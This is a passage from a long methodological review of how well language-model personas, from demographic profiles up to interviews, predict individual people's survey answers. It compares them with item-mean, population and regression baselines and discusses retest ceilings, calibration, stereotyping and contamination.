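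Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation and added the item mean as a baseline, which predicts each person's answer using the average answer of the other participants. The item mean reached 92.6 percent of retest accuracy, while the twins, which used a detailed record of each person, reached 89.0 percent. Toubia and colleagues had compared the twins with random guessing in the main paper and put a conventional machine-learning benchmark in an online appendix.

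Many papers divide accuracy by retest accuracy and call the result "normalised accuracy". Park and colleagues' interview-based agents scored 85 percent on a measure of this kind. Ahn and colleagues use the same name for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 that is not divided by retest accuracy, so the two are easy to confuse.

Dividing by retest accuracy corrects for people's inconsistency, but it raises the score of a prediction that ignores the person by the same factor. Suppose 90 percent of people say yes to a question in each of two waves, with 5 percent switching from yes to no and 5 percent from no to yes. People repeat their own answers 90 percent of the time. Predicting "yes" for everyone is also right 90 percent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 100 percent. Yet people's earlier answers are informative, because half of those who said no in the first wave say no in the second,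 compared with about 6 percent of those who said yes.

A more revealing scale sets the accuracy of predicting the item mean at 0 and retest accuracy at 100. On that scale, the twins in Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction score about −48.

### Item means, distributions and individuals

Ahn and colleagues distinguish three levels of fidelity. Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each item to match the average human answer. Distributional fidelity also requires the predictions to be spread out the same way as the human answers. Individual fidelity requires each prediction to match the right person's answer. Shuffling a perfect set of predictions among the respondents would leave the averages and distributions perfect but destroy individual fidelity.

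One review covered 77 papers on language models as substitutes for human participants. Among the 52 empirical papers that supported the idea, 35 tested only averages or similar group-level results and 11 tested distributions. The other six compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions, but none reported the item mean as a baseline.

Ahn and colleagues isolate the individual level by subtracting the item mean from both the answer and the prediction. If the average answer to the newspaper question is 2.6 and the receptionist answers 3, her deviation is +0.4. They then compute the squared correlation between real and predicted deviations across all person-item pairs. It is 0 percent if the two are unrelated and 100 percent if they are perfectly correlated. Predicting the item mean for everyone gives a deviation of zero each time, so it explains none of the variation in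 the real deviations.

They applied both tests to predictions for four datasets. Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 100, with definitions that differ between rows.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Squared correlation of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| Megastudy (new studies with people from Twin-2K-500) | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
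| American National Election Studies, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | Socrates, fine-tuned on other experiments | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The item mean was ahead in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. A median baseline also ignores the person but could have done better still, because these accuracies mostly depend on absolute errors, which the median answer minimises.

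The models did capture some information about individuals. In the Megastudy, the 19-study test of digital twins, Ahn and colleagues gave each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study. Across 10,000 reshuffles, the squared correlation never exceeded 0.036 percent, compared with 4.44 percent for the correct pairing. The election result looks the best of the four, but it covers only four items. GPT-3's predictions explained 21 percent of the variation in ideology and 19 percent in party identification, which are closely related, but only 0.05 percent in patriotism.

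### The test-retest ceiling

A low correlation could mean that the model misses a lot, or that people's answers are mostly random. The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 can distinguish these explanations. Ahn and colleagues treat each answer as a sum:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is a person's tendency to give higher or lower answers on everything. The person-by-item signal is a person's stable reaction to a particular question, such as trusting newspapers more than most people do but trusting banks about as much as everyone else. Noise is whatever changes between the two occasions, which were typically about four weeks apart.

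Across 49 ordered items, the two signals accounted for 61.2 percent of the variance in deviations, and noise accounted for the other 38.8 percent. The person-by-item signal made up 54.8 of those 61.2 points. If nothing can predict the noise, no forecast can exceed 61.2 percent in either squared correlation or skill over the item mean on squared error. This limit is called the test-retest ceiling. GPT-4.1-mini's 5.28 percent is about 9 percent of the ceiling, so most of what the model missed was predictable in principle.

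The ceiling is an estimate for these questions and this interval. If some participants remembered their first answers and repeated them, the estimate is too high. Many of the items come from experiments on judgement, and ordinary attitude questions may behave differently. On ten questions about support for government policies, noise made up only about a quarter of the variance. The model did much better on those questions, recovering about a quarter of the person-by-item signal, compared with a tenth over all 49 items. It recovered almost none on the 29 items outside the task these questions came from.

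A person's own earlier answer falls well short of the ceiling because it contains noise too. The two answers correlated at 0.612, so the earlier one explains 0.612², or 37 percent, of the variance in later deviations. Repeating the earlier answer unchanged gives a squared error 2 × (1 − 0.612) = 0.78 times that of predicting the item mean, a skill of 22 percent. Moving the earlier answer 39 percent of the way towards the item mean raises the skill to 37 percent. On items with a retest correlation below 0.5, repeating the earlier answer is worse than predicting the item mean, which is another reason not to treat retest accuracy as an upper limit.

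### What richer personas and training added

The Megastudy by Ahn and colleagues compared personas of increasing detail using GPT-4.1. At a temperature of zero, the squared correlation of deviations was 0.10 percent with an empty persona, 2.19 percent with demographics, 2.50 percent with a written summary of the person's psychological profile and 4.44 percent with the person's full survey record. At the default temperature, the full record gave 3.05 percent with GPT-4.1, 2.19 percent with GPT-5 and 2.81 percent with Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer models had no clear advantage. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

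The records contained more information than the language models extracted from them. Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid overfitting, on the same records. For people outside its training data, it reached 9.00 percent in the Megastudy and 15.35 percent in Twin-2K-500. It had the advantage of training on other participants' answers to each target item, which the language models were not given. Wrong averages also caused part of the language models' shortfall, but correcting them raised GPT-4.1's result only from 4.44 to 5.70 percent.

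*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) found a similar gap with 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey. A statistical model could predict 19 percent of the variance in their attitudes from the facts in the personas, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. The answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini correlated with the respondents' answers at 0.28 and 0.26.

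Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, made individual predictions worse in two of Ahn and colleagues' comparisons. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' Twin-2K-500 answers raised the typical spread of its Megastudy predictions on an item from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the person-by-item signal the model recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percent of the variance in deviations, and the average error in its item means rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on 500 personas reduced the recovered signal in Twin-2K-500 from 5.67 to 0.52 percent.

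A fine-tuned model can do much worse on new studies than on those it was trained on. Among the SocSci210 models, the version of Socrates trained to imitate human answers had a squared correlation of 7.57 percent on the 170 studies in its training data and 0.73 percent on 40 others. GPT-4o-mini, without any such training, got 1.50 percent on the first group and 1.77 percent on the second.

### Good ranking with poor calibration

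A correlation can be perfect even when the predictions are far from the real answers. Suppose three people answer 2, 3 and 4, and a model predicts 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. The correlation is 1 because the predictions rise evenly with the answers, but the model predicts 4.0 for the person who answered 2. Adding a constant to every prediction, or stretching or shrinking the differences between people, leaves the correlation unchanged. A squared correlation also ignores direction, so a model that predicted 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0 for the same three people would still score 100 percent.

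For squared error, the connection between correlation and skill is exact. Let r be the correlation on one item, s the spread (standard deviation) of the predictions divided by the spread of the human answers, and b the error in the average prediction, also in units of the human spread. As a fraction, skill over the item mean is

skill = 2rs − s² − b²

If the average is correct, the best spread equals the correlation, and any spread more than twice the correlation makes the model less accurate than predicting the item mean. The exaggerated predictions in the earlier kappa example had a correlation of 0.316 and a spread of 1, so their skill was −37 percent.

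This explains how a model's predictions can contain information about individuals and still score worse than a prediction that ignores them. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's correlation was a little over 0.2 while its typical spread was 0.63, which is too large for that correlation even before counting the errors in its averages. Suchecki and Florès found both excess spread and shifted averages. In Gemini's answers, the personas accounted for variation equal to 62 percent of the human variance, compared with 19 percent among real people, and each model's answers were shifted up or down by a different amount. A correlation doesn't reveal either problem, but it does show whether there is information worth recovering by recalibration, so a study should report it alongside a proper score.

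Researchers also need to compute the correlation separately for each item, or remove the item means first. Otherwise, the item mean can correlate well with one person's answers across questions, because some questions get higher answers from everyone. In the Megastudy, the item mean had an average correlation of 0.415 with a person's answers, compared with 0.350 for GPT-4.1.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

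When two forecasts have similar scores, a confidence interval for the difference is more useful than one for each score. A person with unusual opinions is hard for both forecasts to predict, and comparing the forecasts on the same people cancels much of that shared difficulty. Chen and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew a new sample of test cases from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and computed the difference between the model and the reference on that sample. They repeated this 500 times and took the middle 95 percent of the differences as the interval. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 across people, pairing narrows the interval as much as having ten times as many respondents.

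An ordinary bootstrap treats every answer as independent, which is wrong when the same people answer many items. If each person answers 40 items and the score differences within a person have a correlation of just 0.05, the interval is about 1.7 times too narrow. Resampling people, with all of each person's answers kept together, corrects this. The correction hardly changed Chen and colleagues' results, because few people in their test samples answered more than one item. It matters more in Twin-2K-500, where each participant answered 37 of the 49 items, and Ahn and colleagues resampled whole participants. A study would have to resample the items as well to support a claim about survey questions in general. Doing so with Chen and colleagues' ten General Social Survey items would give wide intervals.

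### Survey items in the training data

Many surveys' questions and results are public, so a model may have been trained on them, a problem researchers call data contamination. This also complicates the argument about fairness, because a model that has learned the published answer shares is using human answers to the item too.

A model can learn from published percentages how the public answers, but not which person gave which answer. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that contamination would make a model's population estimates look better than they should, but would not explain its failures with individuals. A strong individual result deserves more suspicion, because anyone can download Twin-2K-500 with every participant's answers, and newer models may have trained on them. Socrates' results were ten times better on the studies in its training data than on the others, which suggests how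 misleading this could be.

A model's own reports only partly reveal which survey results it has memorized. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes 180 requests that named the survey, wave and item and let the model reply "unknown", which it did every time. Yet requests that forced the model to recall a figure improved its estimates by 0.54 and 1.57 percentage points. The errors suggest that it wasn't copying a table. For example, naming the source moved its estimate of the share of people who had been victims of a crime from 8.4 to 10.1 percent, when the true figure was 3.9 percent. The model may still have memorized the results imprecisely.

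Well-known questionnaires carry more risk of contamination. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found stronger signs of it for the 44-question Big Five Inventory and a values questionnaire than for two less cited questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory, a personality test, is also part of the Twin-2K-500 personas.

Another check is to compare surveys from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten items from a German election study that were asked in both 2021 and 2025. One of the models it uses, gpt-oss-120b, has a June 2024 cutoff. The researchers chose the items using only the 2021 data, so the later answers couldn't influence the selection. But reported cutoffs can be wrong, and opinion on many topics changes slowly enough for old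 results to predict new ones. New questions asked after the model's release are a cleaner test.

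## Do demographic personas predict individual answers?

Facts such as age, education and religion only weakly predict how a particular person will answer most attitude questions, and language models' forecasts from those facts usually score no better than simple statistics. The main exceptions are questions closely tied to group identity, such as which party someone votes for.

### How much demographics can tell

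Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used ten datasets in which people had rated short texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness. They used regression to separate the text's influence from that of the rater's characteristics, which always included demographics and sometimes political attitudes or habits. The raters' characteristics explained less than 10 percent of the variance in ratings in nine datasets and 10.6 percent in the tenth. By contrast, respondents' characteristics explained 72 percent of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012, partly because those characteristics included political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics.

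Hu and Collier then checked whether language models could use this information where it existed. They took 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies and described 600 respondents at two levels of detail. For each question and level of detail, they compared the share of variance explained by a regression with the share explained by a model's predictions. Tulu-2-dpo-70b, one of the best models they tried, reached 81 percent of the regression's figure. But when the regression explained less than 10 percent of the variance, the models' share often fell to zero. The measure is a squared correlation, which ignores calibration, so it may understate how far the models were behind the regression.

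Demographics predict most survey attitudes weakly, more like the toxicity ratings than vote choice. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a logistic regression on demographics predicted 47.0 percent of answers to political questions correctly, compared with 46.6 percent for always guessing the most common answer. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) describes an employee survey in which age, gender, job level, education and employment type were weak predictors of most attitudes to work, although job satisfaction was easier to predict. Even for European attitudes, Suchecki and Florès could explain only 19 percent of the variance.

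A demographic profile contains so little information that a low accuracy may still be close to the best possible. *SocioBench* (2025), a benchmark based on sociological surveys, reports that models given such a profile usually predict 30 to 40 percent of individual answers correctly, and that they do worse for African respondents than for people in Europe, North America or Oceania. Duan and colleagues tested decision models on 277,500 person-question pairs from SocioBench and found them about as accurate as ordinary language models, and much faster. Chen and colleagues point out that SocioBench has no non-AI baseline, so these scores can't show whether the models predict better than a method without AI would.

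### Four models against simple statistics

Chen and colleagues made that comparison by testing two Claude models and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS), which covered 63 countries. They drew about 100 respondents per question and ran each case twice. The WVS personas gave country, age group, sex, education and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. The four non-AI predictors were the most common answer, a demographic lookup table, a logistic regression and a random forest.

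On the GSS, no model beat the lookup table, which got 58.9 percent of answers right. Sonnet 4.6 tied with it (the 95 percent interval for the difference was −2.8 to +2.2 points). But the lookup table used only four of the seven facts in the personas. The logistic regression is the fairer comparison because it used all seven, and it got 62.2 percent right, at least three points more than any model. On the WVS, the models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the lookup table.

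The next table shows the results when the models wrote out a probability for each option. The figure in brackets is the demographic baseline's score on the same cases.

| Survey | Model | Accuracy (%) | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3 (58.9) | 0.84 (0.81) | 0.52 (0.50) |
| GSS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9 (58.9) | 0.84 (0.81) | 0.52 (0.50) |
| GSS | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.9 (58.6) | 1.03 (0.80) | 0.62 (0.50) |
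| GSS | Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 (58.9) | 0.86 (0.81) | 0.53 (0.50) |
| WVS | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.9 (40.4) | 1.76 (1.70) | 0.80 (0.71) |
| WVS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.7 (38.8) | 1.88 (1.85) | 0.81 (0.74) |
| WVS | Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 (40.0) | 2.26 (1.85) | 0.89 (0.73) |
| WVS | Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7 (38.8) | 1.94 (1.85) | 0.82 (0.74) |

The baseline's score differs between rows because each row leaves out the cases where that model's reply was unreadable. Haiku has the best log-loss on the WVS, but its remaining cases were slightly easier. Compared with the baseline on the same cases, Haiku's log-loss is 4 percent worse and Sonnet's is 2 percent worse, so Sonnet did better.

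The size of the WVS gap depends heavily on the score. Sonnet was 11 points less accurate than the lookup table and its Brier score was 9 percent worse, but its log-loss was only 2 percent worse. This is probably because some of the lookup table's probabilities come from as few as 20 people. On a ten-point scale, a group that small often leaves some options with no answers, and log-loss penalises the table heavily when someone in the test picks one of them. A lookup table with smoother probabilities would probably have beaten Sonnet by more on log-loss.

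Accuracy understates the models' performance because many of their misses were close. When Sonnet gave single answers on the WVS, it was 15 percentage points less accurate than the lookup table, but its average error was only slightly larger, at 1.84 scale points compared with 1.74. The models may have avoided the ends of the scale, which real people often choose on questions such as how important God is in their lives. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's workplace survey, 27 percent of people's answers were at one end of the scale, compared with 3 percent for the median generative model.

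### Too much weight on group membership

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to stereotyping. For each question, they computed the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups, known as η² (eta squared). It is 0 if knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer and 1 if the group determines the answer. Their stereotyping index is η² for the model's answers minus η² for the human answers.

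On some questions, political views explain far more of the variation in the models' answers than in real Americans' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5 percent of the variation among real Americans and up to 67 percent among the models' answers. The share of real Americans with "a great deal" of confidence only ranges from 13 to 24 percent across seven political groups, from the most liberal to the most conservative. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures are about 10 percent for people and 60 to 69 percent for the models.

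Exaggeration on this scale makes predictions worse than giving everyone the average answer, even if the model has the direction of the difference right. The formula from the previous section, skill = 2rs − s² − b², shows by how much. If political views explain 1.5 percent of the variance, predictions based on them have a correlation of at most 0.12 with people's answers, so their spread should be at most 0.12 times the human spread. Predictions that vary as if political views explained 67 percent have a spread of 0.82 times the human spread. Their skill is then 2 × 0.12 × 0.82 − 0.67, or about −47 percent, even if their average matches the human average exactly.

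The exaggeration also affects comparisons between groups. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of answers at the upper end of the scale. In Sonnet's single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the human one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. The model also ranked the wrong group highest in 50 percent of comparisons on the GSS and 72 percent on the WVS. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the gap between education groups was less than 5 points among real respondents and 74 points among simulated ones.

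Two features of the method inflate these numbers. The first is that the model gives a single answer for each person. Suppose 55 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives agree with a statement, so political group explains 1 percent of the variance. Even a model that estimates these percentages exactly will predict that every liberal agrees and every conservative disagrees if it gives only the most likely answer for each person. Political group then explains 100 percent of the variance in its answers.

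The other is sample size. With 100 respondents in seven groups, η² averages 6/99, or about 0.06, even when group and answer are unrelated. This effect is negligible for the human η², which comes from thousands of people. Chen and colleagues don't correct for the difference, and their median index on the GSS was only 0.03 to 0.10. Small samples also inflate the gaps between groups. If each person had an even chance of choosing the upper end of the scale, seven groups of 14 people would still show an average gap of about 36 points between the highest and the lowest. None of this can explain a figure of 67 percent for confidence in banks, but it makes the typical exaggeration hard to judge.

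*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) provides cleaner evidence. The researchers gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three US surveys. For two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, they sampled each answer from the model's probabilities, which avoids the distortion from single answers. They also compared human samples with each other to measure how much difference chance alone makes. Party explained 2.5 to 4.3 times as much variance in the open models' answers as in the human ones, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 times between two human samples. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which gave single answers, the ratio was 7.6.

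Bang and colleagues reduced the exaggeration by randomly assigning each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some departures from the party line. This makes the simulated public more realistic but cannot improve the prediction for a particular person, because the added traits are not based on that person's real views.

Other studies found group differences that were too small or about right. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models 15 demographic facts about each respondent and eight of that person's earlier answers. The models made groups look more alike than they are. They kept differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality, especially between religious and ethnic groups. These results don't directly contradict those of Chen and colleagues, because Wang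 and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of counting single answers, and the earlier answers may have reduced the influence of the demographics.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the demographics in each respondent's prompt with those of a randomly chosen person, while keeping the respondent's own earlier answers. The predictions showed more group differences when grouped by the demographics in the prompt than when grouped by the respondents' real demographics. A model can therefore reproduce a well-known group difference by responding to the demographic label, without predicting the individuals in the group any better.

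In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one fact at a time in the profiles of Lithuanian employees. Switching a profile between a managerial and a non-managerial job moved the models' answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Switching the level of education moved the answers by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. The human figure for education is uncertain because only 15 people in the sample had no more than secondary education.

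The exaggeration therefore seems strongest for politics, and it varies by question and group. Shrinking every predicted group difference by the same factor would make some of them less accurate.

### Fourteen decision models and 100 employees

The most thorough test of probability forecasts from demographic profiles is Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study of decision models, which also used the Lithuanian survey. The 263 employees answered 68 items about their job performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. The researchers picked 100 employees as test cases and gave each model eleven facts about each person: country, gender, age, education, position, two measures of length of service, sector, company size, and ratings of how intense and how relevant recent changes at work were.

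The researchers used the other 163 employees' answers to build two references, a population distribution from the answer frequencies and a regression on the same eleven facts. The main score was the ranked probability score (RPS).

The table gives each forecast's skill relative to the population distribution. A negative number means the forecast did worse than using that distribution for everyone. "Own average" gives everyone the model's average forecast for the item. "No profile" is the model's forecast without any facts about the person, and "shrunk" is a mixture of the model's forecast and the population distribution.

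| Forecast | Skill (%) | Own average | No profile | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef | −6 | −7 | −9 | 0.6 |
| Liquid d1 | −8 | −9 | −16 | 0.9 |
| Clef Flash | −18 | −18 | −75 | 0.7 |
| Jev 1.13 | −18 | −15 | −40 | 0.7 |
| Mercury Decide | −32 | −21 | −24 | 0.4 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −55 | −51 | −81 | 0.0 |
| Regression on the profile | 1.0 | | | |
| Uniform | −42 | | | |

All fourteen decision models were worse than the population distribution, by 6 to 55 percent, and none of the intervals included zero. On log-loss, they were worse by 7 to 62 percent. Two models, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Solar Decide Flash, also had a worse RPS than the uniform forecast. The regression improved on the population distribution by 1.0 percent, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.8 percent, so even a method trained on real answers gained very little from these profiles.

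Most of the models' loss came from errors in their average forecasts. Clef Flash, for example, did 18 percent worse than the population distribution whether it gave each person a separate forecast or everyone the same one. Separate forecasts beat the model's own average forecast for only seven of the fourteen models. For Mercury Decide, separate forecasts added another 11 points of loss.

The averages may have been wrong partly because of when the survey took place. The employees answered in March and April 2020, during Lithuania's first COVID-19 lockdown, but the profile doesn't mention the date or the pandemic. The population distribution reflects those conditions, while a model has to predict the answers without being told about them. This disadvantage is common because surveys often take place in circumstances that a demographic profile doesn't capture.

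The forecasts contained some information about individuals. The average rank correlation between a model's expected answer and the person's real answer was 0.10 to 0.19, about the same as the regression's 0.15. But even a perfectly calibrated forecast has little skill when the correlation is this low. If 0.15 is treated as an ordinary correlation, the maximum skill on squared error is 0.15², or about 2 percent.

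To get that small gain, a forecast has to stay close to the population distribution. Differences between people made up only 1.2 percent of the variance in the regression's forecasts, but 2.4 to 30 percent in the decision models'. The decision models ranked people about as well as the regression did, but their forecasts varied far too much from person to person.

Generative models did even worse. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė collected repeated answers from 31 models for each employee and used the frequency of each answer as the forecast. These forecasts were 41 to 104 percent worse than the population distribution (median 57 percent), mainly because the repeated answers varied so little. For all 31 models, pooling a model's answers for all the employees predicted each person better than using only its answers for that person, by a median of 27 percentage points.

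Reducing a forecast to a single answer removed most of its value. When the researchers rounded each decision model's expected answer to the nearest scale point and treated it as certain, the loss grew to between 48 and 105 percent. A single reply from a generative model scored a median of 78 percent worse than the population distribution.

### What shrinking repairs

The "shrunk" column shows a simple correction. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the new forecast is

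new p(k) = w × model's p(k) + (1 − w) × population share of k

Jev's forecast for how often the young employee would say she can plan her work to finish on time was 0.01, 0.15, 0.53, 0.30 and 0.01 across the five answers. If other employees' answers were distributed as 0.03, 0.07, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.25 (invented shares), giving Jev's forecast a weight of 0.15 would produce a new forecast of 0.03, 0.08, 0.25, 0.43 and 0.21. This is close to the population shares but gives slightly more probability to "sometimes", the most likely answer in Jev's forecast.

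Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė chose the weight for each respondent using the other 99. The best weights were between 0.05 and 0.25, so at least three-quarters of each new forecast came from the population distribution. Skill rose to between −0.5 and 0.9 percent, with Microsoft-Decision-1 improving from −55 percent to zero.

This correction fixes both the wrong average and the excessive spread, but it can't add information about the person. The improvement is partly automatic, because a weight of zero always gives a skill of exactly zero. No model's shrunk forecast was clearly better than the population distribution. The correction also requires real answers to the same items. A researcher who has those answers can instead fit the regression, which did slightly better and doesn't need a language model.

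Shrinking is still useful when a model's forecasts contain information that a small dataset can't supply, for example when the persona includes an interview. Forecasts based on demographic profiles contained almost no such information for shrinking to recover.

### Forecasts with and without a persona

Another way to measure how much a persona helps is to remove it from the prompt. Taday Morocho and colleagues did this for 31 World Values Survey items and more than 70,000 person-item pairs from the United States. They asked two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, each question once per person. They measured both accuracy and closeness. Closeness is 1 for an exact match and, on ordered items, falls as the prediction gets further from the person's answer.

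| Forecast | Accuracy without persona (%) | Accuracy with persona (%) | Closeness without persona | Closeness with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0 | 36.6 | 0.621 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1 | 39.8 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| Random guess | 27.3 | | 0.537 | |

Adding a persona made no statistically significant difference in any comparison. Both models clearly beat random guessing without any information about the respondent, so beating it mostly shows that they could predict which answers are common in the United States.

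The persona hardly changed the results for most items, but it changed a few a lot. For example, it made both models more accurate on confidence in the United Nations. The largest changes by demographic group tended to be in small groups, where chance has the most influence. Llama-2 and a model with four billion parameters are weak by 2026 standards, so this test is little evidence of what a strong model could do with the same facts.

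Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's newer models gained much more from a profile, but mostly because profiles moved the models' average forecasts closer to how Lithuanian employees answer. The profile improved the forecasts of 11 of the 13 decision models that could be tested without one. Jev went from 40 percent worse than the population distribution to 18 percent worse, and Clef Flash from 75 to 18 percent worse. But giving everyone Clef Flash's average forecast with profiles was also 18 percent worse, so the differences between its forecasts for different people added nothing.

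Giving each respondent someone else's persona from the same sample is a better control than deleting the persona, because it keeps the improved average and removes only the match between each forecast and the person.

### Larger and newer models

Very small models are worse at predicting individual answers. Llama-3.1-8B was about eight points less accurate than the other three models on the General Social Survey (GSS), and *SocioBench* also found that accuracy rises with size. Above that size, more capable models have done little better. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals' GSS answers no better than the smaller Haiku 4.5 and had a higher stereotyping index.

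Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases from the same developers, using an overall similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. It combines the match in answer shares, the correlations between items and three other properties of the simulated sample. The newest release scored lower than its predecessor in 8 of 10 product lines, and in 5 of them the drop was larger than the sampling noise. No line improved by more than the noise. These are some of the scores:

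| Product line | Similarity scores, oldest release first |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.7: 0.79; 4.8: 0.74; 5.5: 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.6: 0.59; 5: 0.74; 5.5: 0.73 |
| OpenAI flagship | GPT-5.4: 0.61; GPT-5.5: 0.61; GPT-6.1 Sol: 0.51 |
| Kimi | K2.6: 0.75; K2.7 Code: 0.80; K3: 0.64 |

GPT-6.1 Sol came last of all 47 generative models. It also exaggerated party differences more than any other model in Bang and colleagues' study. The newer models tended to give less varied answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest this could be because assistants are trained to give moderate answers, but they did not test this.

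The count of 8 out of 10 overstates the evidence for a decline. Much of the drop for Claude Opus comes from one noisy component, which measures whether engagement at work links attitudes to performance as it does in the human data. Without that component, the latest Opus scores only 0.02 below its predecessor. When the researchers compared all 11 new models with the 36 older ones, no difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The score also describes the sample as a whole, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse predictions for individuals.

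The one direct comparison of individual forecasts was between two versions of a decision model, Decider v1.1 27B and its predecessor. Both were 8 percent worse than the population distribution, and 98 percent of their rounded answers were the same. Neither this comparison nor the similar results that Ahn and colleagues got from GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that newer models had become better at the task by October 2026.

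### What demographic personas can do

Models predict the direction of group differences better than their size. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed an employee's position, the decision models' scores moved in the same direction as the human difference in 96 percent of cases; for level of education, the figure was 93 percent. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), which fixed its hypotheses before collecting the human answers, found that simulated respondents predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four group comparisons. Such predictions are useful for deciding which questions to ask, even if forecasts for individuals are poor.

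Personas also predict individual answers well when the facts in them nearly determine the answer. In Argyle and colleagues' study, where the persona named the voter's party, GPT-3 matched 87 percent of reported votes. A researcher can check for this in advance by regressing existing answers on the persona fields. If the fields explain only 2 percent of the variance, a prompt built from them is unlikely to predict individual answers well. A language model could find interactions that a simple regression misses, but none has noticeably done so in these tests.

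The results depend on particular models and prompts. Chen and colleagues tried two prompt formats and gave the models no examples of real answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave their decision models the profile in English and the items in Lithuanian, which may have hurt some models' performance. Their generative models answered with little or no extended reasoning. When the researchers had tried more reasoning with six generative models, the similarity score rose for three and fell for three.

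The non-AI methods also had an advantage because they learned from other people's answers to the same items. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) gave language models and conventional machine-learning models the same information about each respondent, and the conventional models predicted individuals better on all three outcomes. Language models that had never seen an answer to these items still recovered some of the differences between respondents. For a new question with no answers to learn from, that may be the only individual-level information available. But the tests above suggest that there is little of it and that the forecasts will exaggerate it.

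## Do values, earlier answers or interviews predict better than demographics?

Interviews and earlier survey answers usually predict a person's answers better than demographics do, but the gain varies a lot. It was large when researchers predicted General Social Survey (GSS) answers from a two-hour life interview, and close to zero when they predicted choices in experiments on unrelated topics. The gain seems to depend mostly on whether the persona contains information relevant to the question.

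### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made the strongest case for rich personas. A voice-based AI system interviewed each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, using fixed questions and generated follow-ups about their childhood, family, work, health, money, religion and politics. The participants then answered GSS questions, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

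The original analysis used GPT-4o. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, reports its best-known result as 85 percent normalised accuracy for interviews, against about 70 percent for demographics. People in this sample repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3 percent of the time, or about 75 percent when normalised by that rate. Predictions from interviews therefore scored about ten points above this baseline, which ignores individual differences, and GPT-4o's demographic personas scored below it.

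The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The demographic personas contain age, sex, race, party and ideology. The third column rescales each accuracy so that the most common answer scores 0 and the participants' own retest scores 100.

| Information in the persona | GSS accuracy (%) | Position between most common answer and retest | Brier skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4 | 5 | 3 |
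| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7 | 2 | |
| Interview | 69.4 | 50 | 21 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 | 50 | |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 67 | 28 |

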